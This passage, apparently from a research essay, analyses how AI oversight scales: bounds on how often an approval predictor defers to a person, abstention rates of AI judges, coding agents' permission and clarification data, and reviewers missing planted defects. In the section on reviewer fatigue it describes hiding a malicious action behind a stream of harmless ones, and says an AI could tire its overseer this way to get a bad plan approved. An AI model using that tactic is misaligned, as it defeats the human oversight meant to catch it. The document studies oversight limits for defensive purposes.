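This condition is less restrictive than it sounds because it applies to single steps, not whole plans. A chess player who finds the best move half the time will play 40 best moves in a row about once in a trillion games. An agent that did this in every game would be far stronger, even though the player might have made any one of its moves. Likewise, an accelerator design could consist of steps a physicist might take, combined in a way no physicist would arrive at.

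But the advisor must also be sane in every state, including states that only the agent's plan would lead to. A physicist who had to take over halfway through building an accelerator they didn't understand might easily ruin it. The agent could keep notes explaining each step so that the physicist could take over sensibly. But the notes would have to be accurate and understandable, which again raises the problem of extending the overseer's competence.

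The first condition is also strict. The agent treats anything the advisor might do as safe, however unlikely. If the advisor has a one-in-a-billion chance of wiping the backups by accident, the guarantee no longer holds, because the agent might treat wiping them as permissible and do it deliberately.

Kosoy's agent also sees rewards, so it can find out that moving the logs works better even though the advisor usually compresses them. An approval predictor learns only from the overseer's verdicts, so it can't discover that the overseer is wrong about which of two plans is better. The policy might have a separate measure of success, such as how much disk space it frees, but then somebody has to make sure that the measure captures what people want.

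*New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the result, says that the models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions, but that Kosoy thinks they capture some of the most essential features of the problem.

### A limit that holds for any sequence of questions

KWIK learning provides the best reply to the claim that deferral rates must climb, though its bounds are often discouragingly high. A KWIK bound holds for every possible sequence of questions, including, as Li and colleagues intended, sequences that depend in complicated ways on the learner's own behaviour. It therefore still holds when a new policy replaces the old one.

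With 100 experts, for example, the predictor asks at most 99 questions, whatever the policy. A more capable policy may make it ask them sooner, and may lead to questions that the old policy never would have. If the policy takes 10,000 actions a day, 99 questions are about 1% of the first day's actions and 0.003% of the first year's. In the earlier example, the predictor took at most 1,023 questions to learn a spending limit. Once it has learned the limit, even a far more ambitious policy can't make it ask about spending again.

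So greater capability alone doesn't raise the deferral rate. This reply works only if the overseer's answers follow a fixed pattern that the predictor can learn, and a real overseer's answers may not.

The query rate does not keep falling if the overseer changes the rule. Experts that the predictor has eliminated may now be right, so it has to start again. If the rule changes every month, and somebody tells the predictor each time, it may have to ask 99 questions a month. This creates a tension with the proposals for extending overseers' competence, because an overseer who learns to see why a design is safe will approve things they used to refuse, which makes the predictor's record of their earlier answers partly out of date.

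The pattern must also extend to actions that nobody has thought of yet. Li and colleagues consider questions that fall into separate areas, each with its own rule. A learner can run a separate KWIK algorithm in each area, but its total bound is the sum of the bounds for each area. Ten areas with 100 experts each can take 990 questions.

When answers are noisy, the total number of questions grows slightly faster than the number of areas, because the learner must be more certain about each area to remain equally certain about all of them. Estimating the inconsistent overseer's verdict on one recurring action took 185 questions. For ten such actions, the learner must ask 300 times about each, or 3,000 in all, to have the same 95% confidence that all ten estimates are accurate.

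If each new policy opens up areas with rules of their own, the total number of queries has no fixed limit. The disagreement about rising rates is then about how much an overseer's answers in old areas reveal about their answers in new ones. The queries should run out if a few general principles determine most verdicts, but not if each new technology needs a fresh judgement.

The predictor's hypotheses may also all be false. Li and colleagues require the number of questions to stay within the bound even then, but the predictions may be inaccurate. The predictor could therefore stop asking questions, as the bound requires, and still be wrong about the new actions. Li and colleagues left open how to adapt KWIK learning to this case.

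### When the overseer doesn't know either

In KWIK learning, only the learner can say "I don't know". The overseer always has an answer, although it may be noisy. But the overseer of the particle accelerator might have to say "I can't tell".

The predictor's uncertainty about what the overseer would say is different from the overseer's uncertainty about whether to approve. With the shared log directory, the predictor couldn't predict whether the overseer would approve, but the overseer could find out by checking who read the logs. With the accelerator, the predictor may be certain that the overseer would say "I can't tell". It then has no need to defer, because it can already predict the answer, but nobody has approved the design.

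This can make the deferral rate misleading. Suppose the improved coding agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 3,000 of them unfamiliar, and the overseer can't judge 2,900 of those. At first the predictor defers all 3,000. Once it has learned to recognize the kinds of action the overseer can't judge, it blocks those outright and defers only the other 100. The deferral rate has fallen from 30% to 1%, well within the overseer's budget of 200 questions a day. But the policy still can't carry out 29% of its actions, which may include the ones that made it better than its predecessor. The number of actions the predictor blocks therefore matters as much as the number it defers.

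If the predictor is trying to learn which actions are acceptable, and not just what the overseer would say, asking doesn't help either. Suppose 60 of 100 experts predict that an accelerator design is safe and 40 predict that it isn't. If the overseer can't tell who is right, the predictor can't eliminate any of them and will be just as uncertain about the next design. The limit of 99 questions no longer holds, because it assumes that every question eliminates at least one expert, and the predictor could keep asking forever without learning anything.

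The theorems about mentors avoid this difficulty because a mentor chooses an action instead of judging one. If the agent has designed a large accelerator, a physicist who takes over might build a smaller one of a familiar type. This shows what the physicist would do, but not whether the agent's design was safe. The agent can learn to build small accelerators and stop asking, and its falling query rate is no evidence that anyone could have judged the large one.

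A predictor that can tell the two kinds of ignorance apart could at least use the overseer's time better. It would send the overseer only the questions they can probably answer and set the others aside for a slower investigation with more assistance. But these investigations also take people's time, so they need their own time budget.

### A succession of policies

Suppose a policy that stays in the same territory asks T^(3/4) questions in its first T steps. The bound of Plaut and colleagues grows at this rate when a single number describes each situation. The policy then asks 1,000 questions in its first 10,000 steps, or 10%, and about 31,600 in its first million, or 3.2%.

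Suppose a new policy takes over every 10,000 steps and works in new territory, where earlier answers don't help. Each policy asks 1,000 questions, so a hundred policies ask 100,000 in a million steps, and the overall rate stays at 10%. But each policy's own rate falls, from 32% over its first 100 steps to 18% over its first 1,000 and 10% over all 10,000.

Most real changes would probably be less complete. The table assumes that each new policy spends part of its time in new territory and the rest in territory that all the policies share.

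| Share of each policy's steps in new territory | Questions in a million steps | Average rate | Rate after very many policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31,600 | 3.2% | tends to 0 |
| 10% | 47,000 | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 78,300 | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 10% | 10% |

The shared territory eventually produces few questions, but the new territory keeps producing them, so the rate levels off above zero. It doesn't rise even in the last row. It would rise only if each policy departed further from its predecessor than the previous one did, or if its new territory were harder to learn. For example, if the share of new territory rose from 10% to 50%, the rate would eventually rise from 1.8% to 5.9%.

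The number of steps between changes also matters. If a policy in wholly new territory lasted a million steps instead of 10,000, it would question the overseer at only 3.2% of them. But if it took those million steps in the same number of days as the 10,000, the overseer would have to answer about 32 times as many questions a day.

The questions also cluster after each change. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) introduced a standard that fits this situation, called PQ learning. The learner must make few errors on the new policy's actions, but its abstention rate has to be low only on the old policy's actions. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that a low abstention rate on the new actions is impossible in general, because they may be very different from the old ones.

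As in Kalai and Kanade's bound, the guarantee weakens as the statistical distance between the old policy's actions and the new one's grows. At a distance of 0.3, a predictor that defers 1% of the old policy's actions may defer up to 31% of the new one's, so an overseer who had planned for 1% could face 31% as soon as the policy changes.

A company may also switch thousands of agents to a new policy at once, and they may all reach unfamiliar situations together. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano listed as unsolved the similar question of whether all the well-behaved systems might stop and wait at the same time. The company could switch a few agents first and let the predictor learn from the overseer's answers before switching the rest. This would spread out the questions, and would also reduce their total number if the agents share a predictor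 and face similar situations.

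## What measured deferral rates show

Some of these calculations can be tested against measured rates. Researchers have counted how often game-playing agents ask for help, how often AI judges abstain, and how often commercial coding agents stop to consult their users. Each rate bears on only part of the argument, because nobody has yet measured how often an approval predictor abstains as the policy it checks surpasses the overseer.

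### An agent that asks too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to run right rather than to get the coin. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent would jump over it and keep running.

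The researchers let this agent ask for help when it seemed uncertain. A second agent, trained on the new levels, then chose the action. They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the first agent's action probabilities, and set the thresholds using the training levels. For example, a threshold that made the agent ask at 20% of steps in training also made it ask at about 20% of steps in the test levels, even though the agent had gone from reliably reaching the coin to ignoring it.

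Help improved the agent's results even when it asked very rarely, but most of its questions came too late. It seldom asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, but asked repeatedly after reaching the right-hand wall and finding nothing there. Asking at random steps worked clearly better than any of the five measures, and about as well as the best anomaly detector the researchers tried. They suspect random questions did well because more of them came early, before the agent had made its mistake.

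Much better timing was possible. Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when the second agent should take over. One received the game's images and handed over control at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal representation of the game. It handed over control less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), because it had learned to do so near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. The researchers concluded that the first agent's representation didn't include the coin. If so, no threshold on that agent's uncertainty could have triggered the handover at the right moment.

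This case is easier than overseeing a superhuman policy, because the helper was better at the game than the agent and could always answer. The agent was also a small network trained on one game. A large language model represents far more of the world, so it would be less likely to miss something as plain as a coin. But a predictor can still fail to represent whatever distinguishes a new plan from an old one, and its deferral rate would not reveal that failure.

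### How often AI judges abstain

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built something closer to an approval predictor in *Trust or Escalate*. Their judges are language models that predict which of two chatbot answers or two summaries people would prefer. A judge abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. The user sets how often the judges must agree with people on the cases they answer, and the method guarantees that level with at least 90% probability.

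The method sets the threshold using a few hundred cases, usually 500, with known human preferences. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it calculates how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, given the errors so far, and stops before that figure exceeds the permitted rate. To estimate confidence, the researchers show the judge examples of several people's preferences and have it answer as each of them would. If the answers differ, confidence is low.

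Each case moves along a chain of judges, from the cheapest to the strongest, until one is confident enough to answer. If none is, the chain abstains.

| What the judges compared | Last judge in the chain | Guaranteed agreement with people | Share of cases with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | GPT-3.5 | 80% | 31.7% |
| Chatbot answers | GPT-4 | 80% | 22.4% |
| Chatbot answers | GPT-4 | 85% | 39.1% |
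| Summaries | GPT-4 | 90% | 44.3% |

Raising the guarantee from 80% to 85% added about 17 percentage points to the abstention rate. Simulating five people instead of one lowered the abstention rate at the 85% guarantee only slightly, to 36.8%.

These rates are very high for such loose guarantees. If a predictor deferred 22.4% of a coding agent's 10,000 daily actions, the overseer would receive 2,240 questions, eleven times the budget of 200 in the earlier examples. It could also be wrong about up to a fifth of the 7,760 actions it didn't defer.

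How often a judge abstained depended heavily on its strength. In a simpler version of the method, each model judged summaries alone, with a target of 90% agreement. Mistral-7B, the weakest, abstained on 94.4% of cases, GPT-3.5 on 90.6% and GPT-4 on 42.3%. This version often missed its target, so the rates are not error-controlled, but they clearly fall as judges get stronger. All three models are now far behind the best available, so current judges would probably abstain less on the same cases.

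Some abstentions would remain however good the judge was. Jung and colleagues collected several people's opinions on each case. On average, 90.2% of those people sided with the majority on cases the judges had answered, and 81.5% on cases where the judges had abstained. The judges were therefore abstaining partly on questions that people disagree about, as the researchers in TASTE did about research proposals, and asking one more person doesn't settle such questions.

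The experiment also offers some evidence against rising deferral rates. Jung and colleagues set the thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested the judges on answers from others. The guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs, and the judges abstained only slightly more often, so unfamiliar systems don't always cause many more deferrals. But the researchers split the chatbots at random, so the ones in the test were not systematically more capable. People could also still compare all their answers.

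A system that must catch every dangerous action has to defer far more often. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan had a language model score the risk of 125 deliberately hard actions. Catching every dangerous action meant sending nearly every safe one to a person too. Claude Sonnet, a stronger model used in place of Claude Haiku, could safely approve only a small fraction of the actions by itself. Most everyday actions are easier than these, so the result describes only the hard cases a policy handles.

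The labels were also uncertain, because three simulated reviewers with different temperaments agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. The most lenient called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. A predictor trained on one of these two would get many of the other's verdicts wrong, so the deferral rate would depend on which reviewer's approval the system needed.

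### Low rates from overconfidence

In Jung and colleagues' comparisons with GPT-4, the method with the lowest abstention rate treated the judge's confidence as accurate. For a target of 85% agreement, GPT-4 answered whenever its confidence was at least 85%. This method abstained on 4.8% of chatbot comparisons but reached the target in 0.1% of runs. The chain with tested thresholds abstained on 36.8% and reached the target in 91% of runs.

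Ordinary ways of measuring a model's confidence overstate it. When Jung and colleagues used the probability GPT-4 gave to its own answer, the average gap between its confidence and its rate of agreement with people was about 22 percentage points on one benchmark. Simulating different people reduced the gap to less than 10 points. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 37 points to less than 8. The weakest judge was the most overconfident, which is worrying if the overseers' trusted judge is weaker than the policy.

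To see how this distorts a deferral rate, suppose a policy takes 1,000 actions, 300 of them new kinds of action. The predictor judges 99% of the familiar actions and 70% of the new ones correctly, and it should defer whenever its chance of being right is below 95%. The table compares a predictor whose confidence matches its accuracy, one that is 97% confident about every action, and one that has learned to judge the new actions.

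| Predictor | Actions deferred | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its own accuracy | 300 | 7 |
| Overconfident | 0 | 97 |
| Has learned to judge the new actions | 0 | 10 |

The overconfident predictor and the competent one have the same deferral rate. To tell them apart, someone has to check the predictions they did not defer. In a random sample of 100 of these from each, the overseer should find about ten errors by the overconfident predictor and about one by the competent one.

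Overconfidence can also hide a trend. If 600 of a better policy's actions are new in kind, instead of 300, the first predictor's deferral rate doubles. The overconfident predictor still never defers, and makes 184 errors instead of 97. Similarly, the CoinRun agent kept asking questions at the same rate when its training stopped being a good guide.

### How often coding agents ask

In a study of agent autonomy published in February 2026, Anthropic examined 500,000 interactive sessions in which people used its coding agent, Claude Code, for real work. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

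The argument for rising rates also predicts an increase, but for a different reason. The sessions varied in how hard the task was, not in how far the agent surpassed the user. Hard tasks contain more choices and more vague instructions, and an agent may ask about those even if the user knows much more than it does. In 35% of the stops Anthropic classified, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval, so it handed over a decision in a little under half. In most of the rest, it sought information, such as test results or a missing password. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

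The overall rate of deferral is low. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, reports that Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0–3.2% of its turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user. Users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns and objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts. Asking first would not have prevented all of these corrections, since some may reflect a change of mind. Still, users pushed back about fifteen times as often as the agent asked, so the absence of a question is poor evidence that the agent knows what they want.

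By contrast, between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is the closest these data come to tracking oversight as a policy improves. But the staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, because they trusted it more, or because they had learned to give better instructions. Anthropic did not measure how many errors the staff missed.

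Experience changes how people supervise. New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had moved from approving each step in advance to watching and intervening when needed. Users who supervise this way answer fewer requests per action, but they can stop a harmful action only if they notice it in time.

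People were less involved in harder tasks, even though the agents asked more questions on them. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions that customers' agents took on the simplest tasks through Anthropic's programming interface, and in 67% of those on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

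The approvals are a doubtful source of training data. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approved 97% of its requests for permission. A predictor that approved everything would therefore agree with them 97% of the time and never defer, but it would be useless as a safeguard. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they seem to look harder at a plan than at a single command. An overseer who can answer only a few queries might do better to review plans.

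Since August 2026, Claude Code on individual and team plans has by default sent most of these requests to an automatic classifier instead of the user. Figures on how people respond to permission prompts will therefore cover a shrinking part of its use.

### Forty-five times the code

Whether an overseer can keep up with a given deferral rate also depends on how many actions the AI takes, and that number is growing fast. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 filing to go public that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024 (Business Standard, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). Claude wrote over 90% of the code they contributed in September.

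If actions grew in proportion to code and each engineer could answer as many questions as before, the deferral rate they could handle would fall by a factor of 45, for example from one action in 50 to one in 2,250. Even the most favourable bound of Plaut and colleagues, which applies when a single number describes each situation, doesn't fall that fast. Under that bound, 45 times as many actions lead to about 17 times as many questions.

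This is only a rough guide. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a "contribution". A long program may also contain no more decisions that need approval than a short one. And engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing, which enlarges the query budget, but by much less than the code has grown. Someone who used to review for one hour of an eight-hour day and now does nothing else has eight times as much time for it.

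The growth is recent. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the figure for the second quarter of 2026 at eight times the 2024 level. This figure counts the code that a typical engineer merged, so it may not be comparable with the average in the filing, and the change of measure may explain part of the jump from 8 to 45.

So far, people have mostly coped by making fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each prompt led to around ten actions on average. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An expert's prompt led to 12 actions and a novice's to five, so those who knew the subject best delegated the most. A person who decides what to build can keep up with far more code than one who approves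 each command, but then nobody reviews most of the choices about how to build it.

Overseers would also get fewer questions if AI systems asked only when an error would matter. In the February study, only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Asking about only those would mean 80 questions for 10,000 actions, well within a budget of 200, but 3,600 questions for 45 times as many actions.

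### Past the query budget

In Turan's simulation of a reviewer who tires, the safest policy sends the reviewer more questions than they can answer properly, but never all of them.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest number to send, out of 125 | Dangerous actions missed at that number | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees all 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 80 | 42% | 57% |
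| 50 | 90 | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the safest setting sends the reviewer more than three times as many actions as they can review properly, because the automatic guard is poor at judging these hard cases. Even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, while any dangerous action the guard approves gets through. With a better guard, the best setting would send fewer actions to the reviewer. Raising the capacity from 25 to 50 also helps more than choosing the best setting at 25.

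An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's tiredness. Turan simulated an attacker hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, a stream of 50 gave the malicious action a 40% chance of approval. When it sent only 26%, the attack always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, the attack succeeded 80% of the time at either rate. An AI system could get a bad plan approved in the same way, by first tiring its overseer with many harmless questions.

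Turan's simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, but real reviewers miss things even when they have only a few tasks and a reason to check.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. The participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a recorded outcome, or 39%.

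They missed the others despite checking. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far the participants got in all 71 cases:

| Step | Cases |
|---|---|
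| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In about half the cases, by the paper's own count, they produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, although its conclusion states that they never did. The largest loss came earlier, when they checked something irrelevant to what could go wrong.

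In 79% of the cases where participants failed to fix the defect, they still rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide than their confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. An overseer could get through about 44 tasks in an eight-hour day at the slower pace and 83 at the faster one, so basing their query budget on the faster pace would overstate it by nearly a factor of two.

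Such reviews let the defective code go ahead. They also reduce later deferral, because the predictor records an approval and learns to let similar code through without review.

Feedback seemed to help. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice may also explain the improvement. A visible failure had a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because the second group had only six people. If it holds up, it favours deferral over reviewing everything, because an overseer who sees only doubtful cases sees fewer successes that could make them complacent. It also favours mixing in some cases with known defects and telling the overseer which ones they missed.

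These were small tasks that any competent programmer could have judged, with defects that the researchers had planted. Even so, self-described beginners fixed only 17% of the hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people lose such skills when they hand the work to agents, so overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. They build on a point from 1980s research on industrial automation, that operators get less practice the more a system does by itself, and are then least prepared when they have to step in. If they are right, the growth rate of an overseer's ability would be negative without help, rather than zero.

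Automatic reviewers don't tire in this way. In the experiment where 1,053 testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. It let through only six commands that a tester had stopped. These results are a strong case for relying less on people when the dangers are ones they can define in advance. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment doesn't show how well a classifier would judge plans that people can't evaluate.

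### The missing curve

No published experiment measures how often an abstaining predictor defers, at a fixed and verified error rate, as the policy becomes more capable than its overseer. That measurement would settle most of the dispute. Engels and colleagues varied the gap between judge and policy in their oversight games, but their judges could not abstain. Jung and colleagues let judges abstain and controlled their errors, but did not vary how capable the judged systems were. The field data cover real policies that improve, but nobody knows how many of the actions taken without asking were mistakes.

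Researchers could run such an experiment now. They could use one group of programmers as overseers, train a predictor on their verdicts about a weak coding agent, and then replace that agent with stronger ones on the same kind of work. For each agent, they would set the predictor's threshold so that it was wrong on no more than, say, 1% of the actions it settled, and count how many it deferred. They would also need to count the actions that were new in kind and those the predictor blocked, because the deferral rate doesn't show either. To check the overseers' verdicts, they could plant defects, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, or use problems that a formal checker can settle. Current models vary widely in capability, but even the best may not be far enough ahead of programmers with good tools for the experiment to represent oversight of a superhuman system.

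Companies could answer part of this question with data from their own work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They note that little data exists on how often AI systems' errors escape human review. They recommend that companies record how researchers divide their time and review how well past oversight worked, and they expect the review to take the most effort.

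The overseer must also answer questions to verify the error rate. Jung and colleagues use the rule that if the overseer checks n randomly chosen predictions and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 2.3/n with 90% confidence. An overseer who can answer 200 questions a day therefore needs at least 230 checks, or little more than a day, to show that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,300 checks, or nearly 12 days. For one in a million, it takes 2.3 million checks, or more than 31 years, and the overseer may have to start again for a new policy.
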